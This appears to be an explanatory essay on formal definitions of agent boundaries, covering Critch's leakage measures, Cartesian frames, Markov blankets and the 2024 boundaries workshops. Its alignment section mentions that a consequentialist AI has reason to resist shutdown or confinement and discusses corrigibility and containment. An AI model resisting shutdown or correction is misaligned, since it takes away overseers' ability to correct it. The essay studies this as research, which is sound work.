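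A natural penalty is the length of the description. We could look for the boundary and decision rule that together take the fewest bits to write down, including the bits needed to correct the rule's mistakes. This length depends on the language we use, but a program of fixed length can translate descriptions between any two general-purpose programming languages, so the shortest descriptions in each can't differ in length by more than the length of that program. For a long record of a complicated animal, the difference may hardly matter. In our example of the person with a stick, which has only a few bits, the translation program would be longer than the whole description, so the choice of language could determine which boundary we choose.

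Experiments can settle some cases that passive prediction can't. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* simulates a system in which an outside schedule determines what happens. The paper measures control by how much information a system's choices can carry into its later surroundings. The system appears to have one bit of control if we wrongly treat the schedule as its own choice, but it has none if we correctly treat the schedule as part of the world. The paper acknowledges that all its measures depend on the choice of variables and time horizon, so the example shows that we can still be wrong about a quantity that depends on such choices.

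A household example is a thermostat connected to a heater that actually runs on a clock. If we draw the boundary around the thermostat and count the heater's switching as its action, the thermostat seems to control the room's temperature. Turning its dial changes nothing, which shows that this causal model is wrong. But this kind of experiment can't settle whether the boundary around a working thermostat should include the heater. That choice depends on our purpose. An electrician replacing the thermostat needs the smaller boundary, and someone calculating the heating bill needs the larger one.

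The right boundary can also change over time. Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between an agent's actions and its observations can shift as the agent gains control and understanding of its environment. Someone who has just picked up a stick may attend to the pressure in the hand, while an experienced user attends to the floor at the tip. A simpler change happens when the person leans the stick against a wall. A tap on the tip reached the brain two steps later while they were holding the stick, but it no longer does. Two observers who draw the boundary in different places can both confirm this by tapping the stick.

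## Does a boundary bring back the Cartesian split?

Researchers began to study embedded agents because models like AIXI separate agent and environment from the start. Yet Critch's definition also divides the world, into viscera (V), active boundary (A), passive boundary (P) and environment (E). Renaming V "memory", A "action" and P "observation" gives the usual diagram of reinforcement learning. A reader of *«Boundaries», Part 3a* pointed out that the formulas for infiltration and exfiltration stay the same under this renaming.

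Critch similarly describes the formalism as a lot like a time-extended Cartesian frame. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) represents an agent with a table. Each row is a way the agent could choose to be, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell holds the possible world that results. So Critch's formalism seems to define the embedded agent by separating it from the world again.

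"Cartesian" can refer to several assumptions: that the agent is perfectly sealed off from its environment, that the division between them is given in advance, that the whole world runs on one clock, that an outside observer sees everything, or that the mind is separate from what it thinks about. Critch makes only some of these assumptions, and some are more harmful than others.

### A seal that can fail

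AIXI's formalism cannot represent a hammer blow to the agent's processor. In Critch's formalism, the hammer belongs to E and the processor to V, so the blow counts as infiltration. A single rule updates the whole world, including every part of the agent, from one state to the next. After a fatal blow, V and A still have values, but the old decision rule no longer predicts them, so Critch's formalism can represent the agent's death, while AIXI's cannot.

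Birth is harder to describe. Another reader of Part 3a asked when a child acquires boundaries, since it grows inside its mother and has none before conception. Leakage comes in degrees, so a boundary can form gradually. But V must have a value in every state of the world, including those before the child exists, and every value of V must be able to occur with every value of A. "Not yet conceived" can't occur with waving, so we would have to add such combinations as states with probability zero, as with the dish of ten molecules.

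### What the definition fixes in advance

AIXI comes with its channels already labelled, whereas Critch doesn't choose a division beforehand. His definition is more like a test we can apply to any proposed division. For example, a world of four light switches has 16 states. If each component has to be one switch, there are 24 ways to assign V, A, P and E. If a component can be any two-valued feature of the state, such as whether two switches match, there are about 1.3 trillion.

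He does require every combination of V, A, P and E to be a state of the world, so the inside could always have been different while the outside stayed the same. This is the most Cartesian part of the definition, and *Boundaries vs Frames* explains why someone would want it. Garrabrant thinks the main problem of decision theory is how to see the world as a function of one's own actions, and dividing the world into agent and environment solves it. An agent deciding between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill can then ask what would happen if it took the five and everything else stayed the same.

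In that post, Garrabrant calls a division of the world's objects a "boundary" and a factoring of its possible states a "frame". He usually prefers frames, partly because someone who starts with a world already sorted into objects has skipped half the problem and may have sorted it wrongly. He also expects us to need several frames at once, with no single finer frame underneath them. The important point for the Cartesian objection is that a frame doesn't divide up matter. A program and the operating system it runs on can be separate factors even if they keep swapping places in the same memory chip.

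He would also relax the rule that everything can vary freely. In his view, a boundary belongs to both the agent and the environment, so the two overlap and must match on the part they share. For example, in a row of three switches, the inside could be the left and middle switches and the outside the middle and right ones. The inside and outside each have four states, but only eight of the 16 pairs of states match on the middle switch. For either setting of the middle switch, the left and right switches can vary independently.

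Garrabrant's condition is weaker than Critch's. Suppose a cell's wall is either small, with room for two molecules inside, or large, with room for five. Five molecules can't fit inside a small wall, so the contents and the wall fail Critch's condition. The cell still meets Garrabrant's condition as long as the contents and the surroundings vary independently for each size of wall.

Garrabrant also objected that Critch's causal graph represents viscera, boundaries and environments as sets of nodes, because he wants them to be features of the world. Critch's components can be any features of the world state, but each one becomes a node at every time step because Critch needs arrows between nodes to distinguish action from perception. Garrabrant acknowledged that his own theory of finite factored sets could not yet handle the direction of information flow, so Critch had no other way to express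 it.

### Boundaries between algorithms

Exact copies are a harder case for the product form. If the environment contains a second machine with the same code and inputs, the two can't choose differently, yet the definition requires a state in which they do. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, handles copies by having an agent choose the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is running, so the agent treats all its copies as itself.

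This gives up the idea that an agent is in one place, but Critch notes that it only moves the boundary problem into the space of algorithms. Suppose two programs read the same description of a game and both print "cooperate", but one of them also prints the time. They compute the same function only if the time doesn't count as an output.

### An agent inside one computation

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) attempt a more direct answer to the objection in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They start with a world that has no division and try to derive one. Their worlds can carry out any computation, and every small part follows the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours.

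The agent is an automaton made of some of these cells, divided into input, output and internal cells. The world's ordinary rule does all its computing. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input cells are the only outside cells that can affect the internal cells over some number of steps, the automaton is equivalent to an agent with a memory acting in a partially observable environment. This is the standard reinforcement learning model of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. The split between agent and environment that AIXI assumes can therefore be proved for certain arrangements of cells.

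The condition is harder to meet when the agent thinks slowly. In the Game of Life, a 10 × 10 block has 44 cells around it that can affect it within one step. If the agent needs ten steps to process an input, 800 outside cells could affect the block in that time, and all of them have to be input cells.

The embedding also limits the agent in ways that AIXI's formalism doesn't. An automaton with 20 internal cells has about a million internal states, so if its input never changes, it must start repeating within about a million updates. It can't read arbitrarily small parts of the world, because its inputs take up space. The world may also go through several steps for each step of the automaton. These limits hold for an automaton of any size, since the world is always larger.

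This approach keeps more of the Cartesian split than the theorem might suggest. All outside influence on any finite block of cells must come through a ring of neighbours, even if nothing ever happens in the block, so the condition doesn't pick out agents. The condition also covers only influences on the internal cells. The outputs depend only on the inputs and the internal state because the definition of an automaton requires it. The lists of input, output and internal cells are also fixed, so a glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, soon moves off the listed cells, as the walker moved out of its fixed blanket.

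In the proof, the environment's state is the state of the entire grid, including the agent's own cells. This fits the idea of embedding, but the state of the grid already determines what the agent will do. To find out what a different action would have led to, we have to overwrite the output cells. The agent with the two bills faced the same problem when it was certain to take the ten.

Lewandowski and colleagues also tested how well ordinary neural networks kept learning when their only input was their own previous actions, but these experiments don't test the embedding.

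### One clock for everything

Both Critch and Lewandowski's group assume that the whole world moves forward in shared time steps. Critch knowingly leaves out relativity, which makes little difference for organisms. Two people who pass each other at 30 metres per second disagree about which events are simultaneous, but for events one metre away they disagree by less than a millionth of a billionth of a second. For events near the closest star after the Sun, they disagree by about 13 seconds, but nothing that happens there can affect either person for four years.

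Garrabrant has a different reason to object to the clock. In a world like Critch's, the present screens off the past from the future, because someone who knows the present state completely can't improve a prediction by also learning what came before. A boundary screens off the inside from the outside in the same sense. The formula is even the same:

$$I(\text{past};\text{future}\mid\text{present})=0,\qquad I(\text{inside};\text{outside}\mid\text{boundary})=0.$$

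If time and boundaries are both mostly about screening off, a theory that starts with a clock assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Garrabrant would prefer to derive time and boundaries from the same idea. As we saw, his theory of factored sets defines "before" without a clock, by comparing the factors that determine two features. It also defines independence using only factors, calling two features "orthogonal" if no factor helps determine both.

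This way of thinking can put a boundary in surprising places. Two people who grew up in the same village share many memories, which might be independent given a description of their upbringing but not given any description of their skin today. Garrabrant therefore suggests that the history of an agent's development could count as part of its boundary. Friston's school similarly replaced blankets at one moment with blankets over whole histories. Critch avoids the problem by asking only about new influence from one time step to the next, but this requires dividing time into steps.

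Garrabrant doesn't offer a replacement. He calls his view of time "not very workable as advice" and writes that using a simple notion of time to say something interesting about boundaries is better than saying nothing. He also explains that when he calls parts of Critch's model "wrong", he means he wishes they were slightly different. The clock is still a drawback of the definition, since a cell can gain or lose its boundary when we change the length of the step.

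### Who sees the whole state?

Calculating infiltration requires the complete state of the world, which nobody inside the world has. In that respect, the definition does take an outside view, that of the theorist. Placing the agent itself outside the world, as AIXI does, is a more serious mistake because it means assuming the agent has abilities that no real agent has.

An agent can sometimes find evidence of leaks in its own boundary from the inside. In the leaky cell with q = 0.1, V fails to match the previous perception about one time in 20. A cell with a perfect wall and an unreliable memory could have the same error rate, but its next perception would match the wrong value only half the time. In the leaky cell, the next perception always matches the wrong value, because the sensor picks up the same coin toss that leaked past it. A cell with enough memory to keep a tally could nearly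 always tell the two cases apart after ten errors, which would take about 200 steps. If the leak came from something the sensor never picks up, the cell might never be able to tell.

Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) work out such limits in *The View from Within* for a world of simple classical particles. An observer in this world is itself a physical system, and part of its state serves as its record. It learns about another system, the object, through an interaction that correlates its record with the object's state. What it can learn depends on how much of its own state counts as its record, what it knows in advance about the starting state of the system it measures with, and whether it is learning about the object's past or future.

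Suppose the observer and the object are single particles, each with a position and a momentum that can be 0, 1 or 2. Together they have 81 possible states, and any interaction between them is reversible, so it only shuffles these states. If nothing is known about how either particle starts, all 81 states are possible both before and after the interaction. The observer's final state therefore gives no information about the object's final state. The observer can still learn the object's earlier state by swapping states with it, but then the object no longer has the properties the observer discovered.

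Now suppose the observer starts at position 0 with an unknown momentum. One possible interaction adds the object's position to the observer's position and subtracts the observer's momentum from the object's, both modulo 3. The observer's position then equals the object's position. The object's position hasn't changed, so repeating the measurement gives the same answer. But the object's momentum has shifted by the observer's unknown momentum. Even if the observer can read its own momentum exactly afterwards, it learns only the size of the shift, not the object's momentum before or after.

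The table gives the best an observer can do if its record contains its entire state. The last column covers repeatable measurements, which must reveal something that was true of the object before the measurement and is still true afterward.

| Known in advance about the measuring system | Object's state before | Object's state after | By repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
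| Half | Everything | Everything | At most half |
| Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything |

The middle row resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although this world is classical and deterministic. An outsider could write down every position and momentum, but an observer inside could never do so using repeatable measurements. A theorist can therefore describe a world completely without assuming that anyone in it could do the same.

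Gonda and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their model. They assume that subject and object are strictly independent, meaning that any state of one can occur with any state of the other, as in Critch's definition. The observer must also know which interaction took place and which starting states were possible, but its physical record doesn't have to contain this knowledge. Their model also can't represent the act of choosing a measurement. It therefore embeds the observer only as a measuring instrument, like a thermometer, and leaves out whoever decides where to put it.

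### A mind behind its senses

Philosophers have had much the same argument about the mind, which is closer to Descartes's own subject. In *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), Jakob Hohwy starts from the theory that everything the brain does serves to reduce error in its predictions of sensory input. On this theory, the brain is related to the world as a statistical model is related to whatever produced its data. Hohwy concludes that the mind is "inferentially secluded" from the world. The mind starts at the sensory receptors and ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain delivers the predictions that move the body. The signals at these two ends form the mind's Markov blanket, and the mind couldn't tell if a demon were producing the same signals.

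Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, accepts that minds have Markov blankets but denies that any one is special. A person consists of blankets within blankets, from cells and gut bacteria up to the whole body, and our interests determine which one we focus on. Blankets also change during a life. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly loses one way of sensing and acting and gains another, but it survives the change. Clark thinks people's blankets change in a similar way when they learn to use a cane, glasses or a notebook.

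The disputed case is the notebook in a well-known thought experiment by Clark and David Chalmers, where Otto, a man with a poor memory, writes down whatever he needs to remember. Hohwy doubted that a notebook does anything to reduce prediction error. Clark replies that an inert part of a system can still help the whole, like the stones that some birds swallow to grind their food.

Hohwy also objected that Otto's mind would have to represent the notebook as an external object while containing it, so one organism would have two overlapping agents. Clark answers with the cane, which is part of the system while a person is using it and outside the system once they have lost it. That explains how an object can cross the boundary, but not how the notebook can be on both sides at once. For that, Clark has to rely on nested blankets. He accepts that there are many of them, and regards what Hohwy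 considers an unattractive consequence as an ordinary fact about organisms.

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, also use Markov blankets against Hohwy, and conclude that the mind's boundary is nested and sometimes takes in objects in the environment. Menary and Gillett (2022), in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, think Markov blankets cannot settle the dispute for either side. They agree with Bruineberg and colleagues that the literature confuses blankets in models with blankets in the world, and add that neither kind is enough to show where the mind ends. The dispute supports their view, because Hohwy and his critics reach opposite conclusions from the same mathematics. Their disagreement must therefore come from other premises, such as whether a part of the mind must itself reduce prediction error.

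Clark and Hohwy are closer on scepticism than they first appear. Clark concedes that if his prior beliefs and the energy reaching his senses stayed the same, he couldn't know whether he was a brain in a vat. Hohwy has pointed out that a demon who wants to convince someone that they have an arm must respond every time they try to move it, so the victim partly controls the demon. His 2026 book, *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, describes our situation as "inescapable causal embedding but with profound epistemic solitude".

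Critch's definition doesn't require this solitude, because a lot of information can reach the inside through P even when infiltration is zero. When the leaky cell's wall is sealed, V always equals the coin toss from two steps earlier, so it holds one bit of information about the environment. If the wall fails one time in ten, V holds only about 0.71 bits about that toss and gains less than 0.01 bits about the next one. Nothing in the sealed cell distinguishes a signal produced by a coin from one produced by a demon, but the sealed cell records the signal more accurately than the leaky cell does.

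## Crossing a boundary: harm, consent and the 2024 workshops

A demon could feed the sealed cell false signals for its whole life without breaching the cell's wall. It matters whether this respects the cell's boundary, because Critch and others wanted the definition for a moral purpose. They hoped to use it to state what it means for a powerful AI system to leave people unharmed and in charge of their own lives, without first working out what everyone wants.

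### Boundaries before preferences

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences because different observers can often check a boundary by counting bits of mutual information, while they can only infer preferences from behaviour. Lakin (2023), in *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety*, gives the example of a bacterium, which we can respect without knowing its preferences by leaving its membrane intact.

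It is usually easier to tell where a person's skin is than what the person wants, but the contrast between boundaries and goals isn't quite so sharp. A simple program's goals may be written in its code, and leakage depends on the time step and the choice of variables.

Critch also conjectures, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, that respect for boundaries is a natural norm of coordination. He compares it to a Schelling point, an option that people converge on without discussion because it stands out to all of them. He expects standard protocols for respecting boundaries to emerge in fairly arbitrary colonies of living systems, because preferences expressed in widely shared concepts, such as information and causation, should be easier to agree on than idiosyncratic ones. He calls this speculation and writes that he thinks "there's a theorem here", but he doesn't state one. A theorem would have to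 specify which colonies it covers, since parasites live among hosts whose boundaries they don't respect. It would also have to show why creatures that can agree on whether a crossing happened should agree not to cross.

Critch's human example is the Belmont Report, an American code of ethics that requires scientists to respect the autonomy of the people they experiment on. He regards the scientific establishment as a kind of superhuman intelligence, so the code is a precedent for how such an intelligence should treat people. But people had to write the code and give it legal force, so the example suggests that the norm can work but not that it emerges by itself.

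Part 3b applies boundaries to eight problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The two that best show how the idea works are corrigibility and unscoped consequentialism. The others are:

- preference plasticity: people's preferences change, and an AI system could change them
- mesa-optimisers: trained systems that are themselves optimisers and may pursue goals their training didn't intend
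- containment: confining a system to a few permitted channels
- mild optimisation: getting a system to stop when it has done enough
- impact regularisation: penalising side effects
- counterfactuals: defining what would have happened if a system had chosen differently.

### Letting the engineers in

A corrigible AI system cooperates when its makers try to correct it. According to Critch, such a system must let people intervene in its workings, for example to shut it down or rewrite its code, and must not interfere too much with their thinking about whether to do so.

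Let V be the running program, P its inputs and A its outputs. An engineer who rewrites the program causes infiltration, because the change to V doesn't go through P. An engineer who types a request to shut down goes through P and causes no infiltration, but then the program's decision rule determines whether it complies. A corrigible system must therefore either let engineers change V directly or have a decision rule that always grants such requests. A thief who makes the same change as an engineer causes the same number of bits of infiltration, so that number can't be used to tell who made the change. Critch therefore concludes that a solution to corrigibility has to prescribe how and when a system should open its boundary.

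This fits awkwardly with his definition of a living system, which must act to keep itself going as a decision-maker, because a system that accepts shutdown will sometimes do the opposite.

The second demand is more problematic. Critch says that an AI system would violate a person's boundary by tampering with their perceptions in a way that reduces their ability to decide on corrections, but the infiltration formula puts no limit on how much the environment can affect perceptions.

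Critch regards preference plasticity as the counterpart of corrigibility, because a person who lets others change their preferences is also opening a boundary. He thinks this often helps people cooperate. His model is the embryo, whose cells exchange signals through channels called gap junctions and build a body together. He hopes the pattern of these cells opening and closing their boundaries will suggest when people should let others influence them, but he doesn't derive a rule.

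### The electrician

Consequentialism, in Critch's sense, means choosing actions only by their results. A system that reasons this way has reason to resist shutdown or confinement, because either could keep it from reaching its goal. Critch instead proposes scoped consequentialism, in which an agent has both a goal and a scope, the set of things it may consider and use in pursuing that goal. Critch believes it would be a mistake to combine the two into one objective function, because the scope constrains how the agent works and even what it thinks about.

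An electrician who repairs a house has a scope of this kind. The customer decides whether to let the electrician in, and after that the electrician should affect the customer's life only through the repairs. Here E is the electrician, P is the repairs, and V is the rest of the customer's life.

Suppose the electrician overhears the customer discussing a television series on the phone and makes a joke about it. The joke reaches the customer without going through the repairs, so it counts as infiltration, but Critch thinks nobody should mind. If the electrician instead rigs the broken thermostat to send messages from the customer's email account, the influence does go through the electrical work, so it doesn't infiltrate the boundary we drew. Critch replies that it crosses other boundaries, because thermostats aren't supposed to send email and electricians aren't supposed to use their customers'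 accounts. That is surely right, but "supposed to" refers to what people expect and have agreed to, which we can't determine from the flow of information.

### Harm, autonomy and cooperation

In 2024, David Dalrymple, known as davidad, was directing a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI at ARIA, a British government research agency. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and Dalrymple, 2024), he says he wants boundaries to formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. He borrows these three categories from the philosopher Garrett Cullity.

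Dalrymple agrees with Lakin that finding the important boundaries in the world, mainly those around humans, and protecting them would provide much of what people mean by AI safety. It wouldn't provide everything, because a factory that pollutes a river might harm people downstream before anything crosses their skin. Clean water and clean air would therefore need their own specifications.

For the third injunction, boundaries would identify the humans in a model of the world so that the system could treat them as players in a cooperative game. Otherwise, a system that could predict people well enough might treat them as part of the environment. Lakin adds that someone who could simulate a person from a detailed brain scan would no longer find that person's boundary a useful abstraction. The scan would help its holder predict the person, but it would not affect Critch's infiltration, because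 it copies what is already inside the person and so adds nothing to a forecast by an observer who knows the inside.

### Does a leak measure a wrong?

If boundaries are to formalise harm and autonomy, a violation should register as a leak. Four familiar cases suggest that it often doesn't.

| Event | Does influence bypass the senses? | Is it a wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Stabbing | Yes | Yes |
| Surgery with consent | Yes | No |
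| Lie | No | Usually |
| Honest advice | No | No |

Suppose one of two bridges is safe, with equal probability for each, and a traveller asks a local which one. The traveller hears the answer (P), believes it (V) and sets off (A). Infiltration is zero whether the local always tells the truth or always lies, because the traveller's belief depends only on what they heard. The mutual information between the belief and the truth is one bit in both cases, since the safe bridge can be inferred as reliably from a belief that is always wrong as from one that is always right. Until a bridge collapses, the decision rule "believe the local" also describes the traveller perfectly.

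Critch distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. When the two paramecia in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* exchange DNA, one crosses the other's boundary without violating it, as long as the other's decision rule keeps operating and leads it to open its boundary.

The amount of infiltration doesn't show this difference. Suppose A includes whether a cell's wall is open or closed at each step. The next V copies P if the wall is closed, and takes in one random bit of the partner's DNA if it is open. A willing cell opens on every second step, following its own internal clock. An unwilling cell never opens by itself, but its partner forces it open at random on one step in twenty. Infiltration averages 0.5 bits per step for the willing cell and only about 0.34 for the unwilling cell.

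We can recover the difference by splitting infiltration in two. Let X be the present V, A and P, let O be whether the wall opens, and let V′ be the next viscera. Then

$$I(O,V';E\mid X)=I(O;E\mid X)+I(V';E\mid X,O).$$

The first term measures how much the environment adds to a prediction of whether the wall opens, and the second measures how much it adds to a prediction of what comes in. The first term is zero for the willing cell, because its own state determines when it opens, and about 0.29 bits for the unwilling cell. This term therefore captures something like consent, and it is small only when the decision to open comes from inside the cell or from what the cell has perceived.

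The formula still doesn't distinguish free consent from consent obtained by deception. If the partner releases a chemical that imitates the signal of a healthy mate, the cell detects it through P and opens, so the first term is again zero.

A leak can also mean that someone drew the boundary in the wrong place. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* applies Critch's measures to "angle shooting", a poker term for gaining an unfair edge without quite breaking the rules. It notes that if the viscera extend past the boundary as drawn, information leaks both ways. We therefore have to be confident that the boundary is in the right place before we call a leak a violation.

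### Permission to cross

Lakin describes a boundary protocol as the conditions under which exceptions can be made to a default ban on boundary violations. Dalrymple's example is a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. Without a protocol, a machine designed to protect boundaries might stop the operation, and the patient could do nothing about it.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple says that Critch's full vision of boundary protocols would be strictly better than his own use of boundaries if it worked, but that he doesn't currently see how to work out the mathematical details. The existing mathematics, which he credits to Critch, covers the boundary but not permission to cross it. He hoped that Critch, perhaps with help from others at the workshop, could indicate how to formalise the rest.

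The surgery shows why this is hard. The patient is unconscious during the operation, so their present decision rule produces no consent. They consented earlier, and the record is a signed form in the hospital's files, which belong to E. A test that uses only the patient's present inside and boundary can't detect that consent. The protocol would need access to the past and a way to match the words "remove the tumour" to some movements of a blade and not others. It would also have to specify what happens if the surgeon finds a second tumour, or if an unconscious patient arrives who was never asked for consent.

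Lakin has suggested starting from individual sovereignty, the principle that nobody may force anyone to do anything they have not agreed to. A doctor and a patient make such an agreement when the doctor promises treatment and the patient promises payment. Lakin also counts laws that oblige bystanders to rescue people in danger as agreements, arguing that people accept them by living in the society. This is a very loose notion of agreement, since most people never had a chance to refuse. If living somewhere counts as consent, a protocol will permit whatever the local law permits.

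### Boundaries that someone has to choose

A reader of the dialogue between Lakin and Dalrymple pointed out that some boundaries, such as property rights and the sovereignty of towns, depend on law and custom and vary widely. The reader saw this as an advantage, because engineers could build systems that protect the boundaries the law already recognises.

Three harder questions concern the body. The first is when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary. The second is whether euthanasia is always a violation if the body's boundary is based on keeping its metabolism going. The third is how much of which toxin one person can give another before it becomes a violation. Everyone breathes out carbon dioxide that others breathe in, and a host who serves a little alcohol isn't poisoning the guests. Measuring the flow precisely in each case wouldn't tell us where to set the limit, so in these cases,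 at least, boundaries aren't more fundamental than preferences.

One response is to use the word "boundary" more narrowly. Before giving his definition, Critch had applied boundaries to social life. His examples included burnout among people who let their work take over, and plans for a "pivotal act", in which one group takes a drastic step on its own to make the world safer. Lakin asked where the membrane is in work–life balance. In Lakin's view, many social boundaries are really preferences, while agents don't set their membranes but maintain them, as a cell does. This is partly why Lakin came to prefer the word "membrane". The narrower word keeps the concept closer to physics, but it leaves out much of what people complain about when they say someone has crossed a line.

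A comment under *«Boundaries», Part 3a* objects on more basic grounds that theorists shouldn't treat closed boundaries as the default and open ones as odd exceptions. The commenter compares boundaries to cars, which are so good at getting people places that someone might forget to get out on arrival, and says that too many boundaries similarly end in loneliness. In the commenter's other example, two people locked in a tiny closet can't have personal space and must find another way to get along. The commenter would therefore ask which boundaries are effective given the situation and the goal.

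This makes boundaries depend on goals, the reverse of what Critch intended. The objection does not refute his definition, because the leakage measures show that paramecia have opened to each other but do not classify it as good or bad. It does weaken the case for banning crossings with a list of exceptions, because if crossings are a normal part of living together, the exceptions will contain most of the moral content.

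### The two workshops

Lakin and Evan Miyazono, the founder of a non-profit called Atlas Computing, organised the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop in Austin, Texas, on 10–12 February 2024. Critch, Garrabrant, Demski and Dalrymple attended with nine others, including Manuel Baltieri, who works on artificial life. Lakin had announced that the workshop would aim to identify promising research directions and empirical projects. The questions included how to define a boundary protocol formally and how to make Critch's definition independent of physical time. Dalrymple considered the definition's single global clock inadequate and preferred a partial order, which records only which events can influence which others. Lakin also suggested protecting computer systems with boundaries enforced by cryptography, so that each process holds keys only to the memory it needs.

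The first workshop was meant to explore what people might want from boundaries. The second, the Mathematical Boundaries Workshop in Berkeley that April, was meant to make design decisions for a concrete model. The organisers invited people with more mathematical training, many of them specialists in category theory, which studies structures through the maps between them. Fewer people came to both events than the organisers had planned, and Dalrymple couldn't attend the second.

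On the first day in Berkeley, one group tried to define things by the wholes they belong to instead of the parts they contain. Another worked on tracking gliders, the moving patterns in the Game of Life. The next morning, Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on control theory. It interested the participants so much that they spent the rest of the workshop on related ideas. They produced several write-ups, including one on generalising the law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics that relates the range of disturbances a controller faces to the range of responses it needs.

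The group did not produce the shared model. Miyazono, who ended up moderating much of the event, wrote afterwards that he had lacked the mathematical background for it. He still wanted a way to specify a boundary violation in one scientific model and reliably identify the same violation in another. For instance, a chemist's and a doctor's descriptions of the same poisoning should agree on whether a violation took place. He also warned that the mathematical problems the group had taken up could lead well away from Critch's division into V, A, P and E.

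### Agreeing on the words first

The Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries*, written by a participant, explains why the conversations were "fraught and halting". After Virgo's talk, a small group wrote down all his key words and symbols. Virgo was thinking of sets and functions between them, but each listener was silently translating his symbols into a different branch of mathematics. The participants had come to discuss the meaning of "boundary violation", but they were still working out how to define "system".

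The proposal is that the organisers of any future workshop should fix the basic words in advance, and that participants should change them only if they can show that they must. It suggests definitions from a theory by the mathematician David Jaz Myers:

- An interface is a kind of socket, which specifies what can go in and out.
- A system is something that has a particular interface.
- An interaction is a way of wiring interfaces together so that the result has an interface of its own.

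A thermostat's interface takes in a temperature and outputs "on" or "off", while a heated room's interface takes in "on" or "off" and outputs a temperature. If we connect each output to the other's input, the combined system has no open inputs or outputs. If we leave the thermostat's dial as an open input, a person can control the combined system. The definitions specify what the parts are and how they fit together, regardless of the mathematics used to describe the inside of each.

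The proposal leaves "part of a system", time and several other notions undefined. It also starts with the interface, which is close to starting with the boundary. A hammer blow to the thermostat doesn't go through any of its sockets, so to describe the blow we would need a second model with more sockets and a rule for which sockets count as proper.

### Beliefs for a thermostat

Virgo's talk was about the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their proof doesn't establish this for every good regulator. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Matteo Capucci, 2025) proves a version that does, by changing what it means to have a model.

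In this model, an agent and its environment each have a state and change in deterministic steps. An observer chooses a good set, the combined states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set, which is a non-empty subset of the good set that the pair never leaves once inside. The largest such set is a viability kernel, like the one we found for the cell that stores food.

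Suppose a thermostat is either heating or idle. At each step the room warms by one degree if the thermostat is heating and cools by one degree if it is idle. The sensor then reads "low" at 19 °C or below, "middle" at 20 °C and "high" at 21 °C or above. "Low" switches the thermostat to heating, "high" switches it to idle, and "middle" changes nothing. If the good set is every state in which the room is from 19 to 21 °C, the largest regulating set has four states: heating at 19 or 20 °C, and idle at 20 or 21 °C.

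Virgo and colleagues use this set to assign beliefs to the agent. A heating thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, because the regulating set pairs heating with those temperatures. After one more step of heating, the room must be at 20 or 21 °C. If the sensor reads "high", only 21 °C is left, and the thermostat switches to idle, a state whose belief includes 21 °C. The beliefs change as a reasoner's would, except that a new belief may be less specific than what could be deduced. By the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently in this way and always imply that its goal is met.

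The interpretation can be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, however complicated the building is. The theorem covers the doorstop as well as a detective whose beliefs follow the evidence as it rules out suspects one at a time. Virgo and colleagues leave a measure of the difference to future work.

They don't apply the theorem to harm, but it handles the lie better than infiltration does. Suppose the thermostat is idle and the room cools from 20 to 19 °C, but someone warms the sensor so that it reads "middle". The false signal comes through the proper channel, so infiltration is zero. The thermostat stays idle, a state interpreted as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21 °C, and the pair has left the regulating set. One step later the room is at 18 °C, outside the good set. Surgery, by contrast, can breach the membrane while the patient stays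 in the viability regime.

The observer still has to supply the good set, and a hotel guest might choose a different one from the person who pays the heating bill. The observer also chooses which system to treat as the agent and where to draw its boundary, because the theorem by Virgo and colleagues explains what follows from a boundary but doesn't find one. They acknowledge this, and mention studying every possible division or ranking divisions by some numerical measure as ways to reduce the observer's role.

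### After the workshops

Seed money left over from the Berkeley workshop paid for three small grants in 2024, listed on the funding site Manifund: about $4,100 for a project by Tushant Jha, $3,000 for Baltieri to travel from Japan to the ILIAD conference, and $3,000 for Thomas Cederborg to work on definitions of autonomy and boundaries. Foresight Institute's *Working Group 3* describes a group that discussed how to define boundaries so that people can understand them and machines can act on them. Virgo continued in a more philosophical direction with a September 2025 talk, listed in Topos Institute's *Topos Colloquium* as "Towards a mathematical theory of intentional systems".

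ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple's programme changed course because general AI systems had improved faster than expected. The programme would build mathematical tools for those systems instead of specialised AI systems of its own. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 statement of the programme's aims by its new director, Ammann, describes tools for proving that software and machinery behave as specified, starting with cybersecurity.

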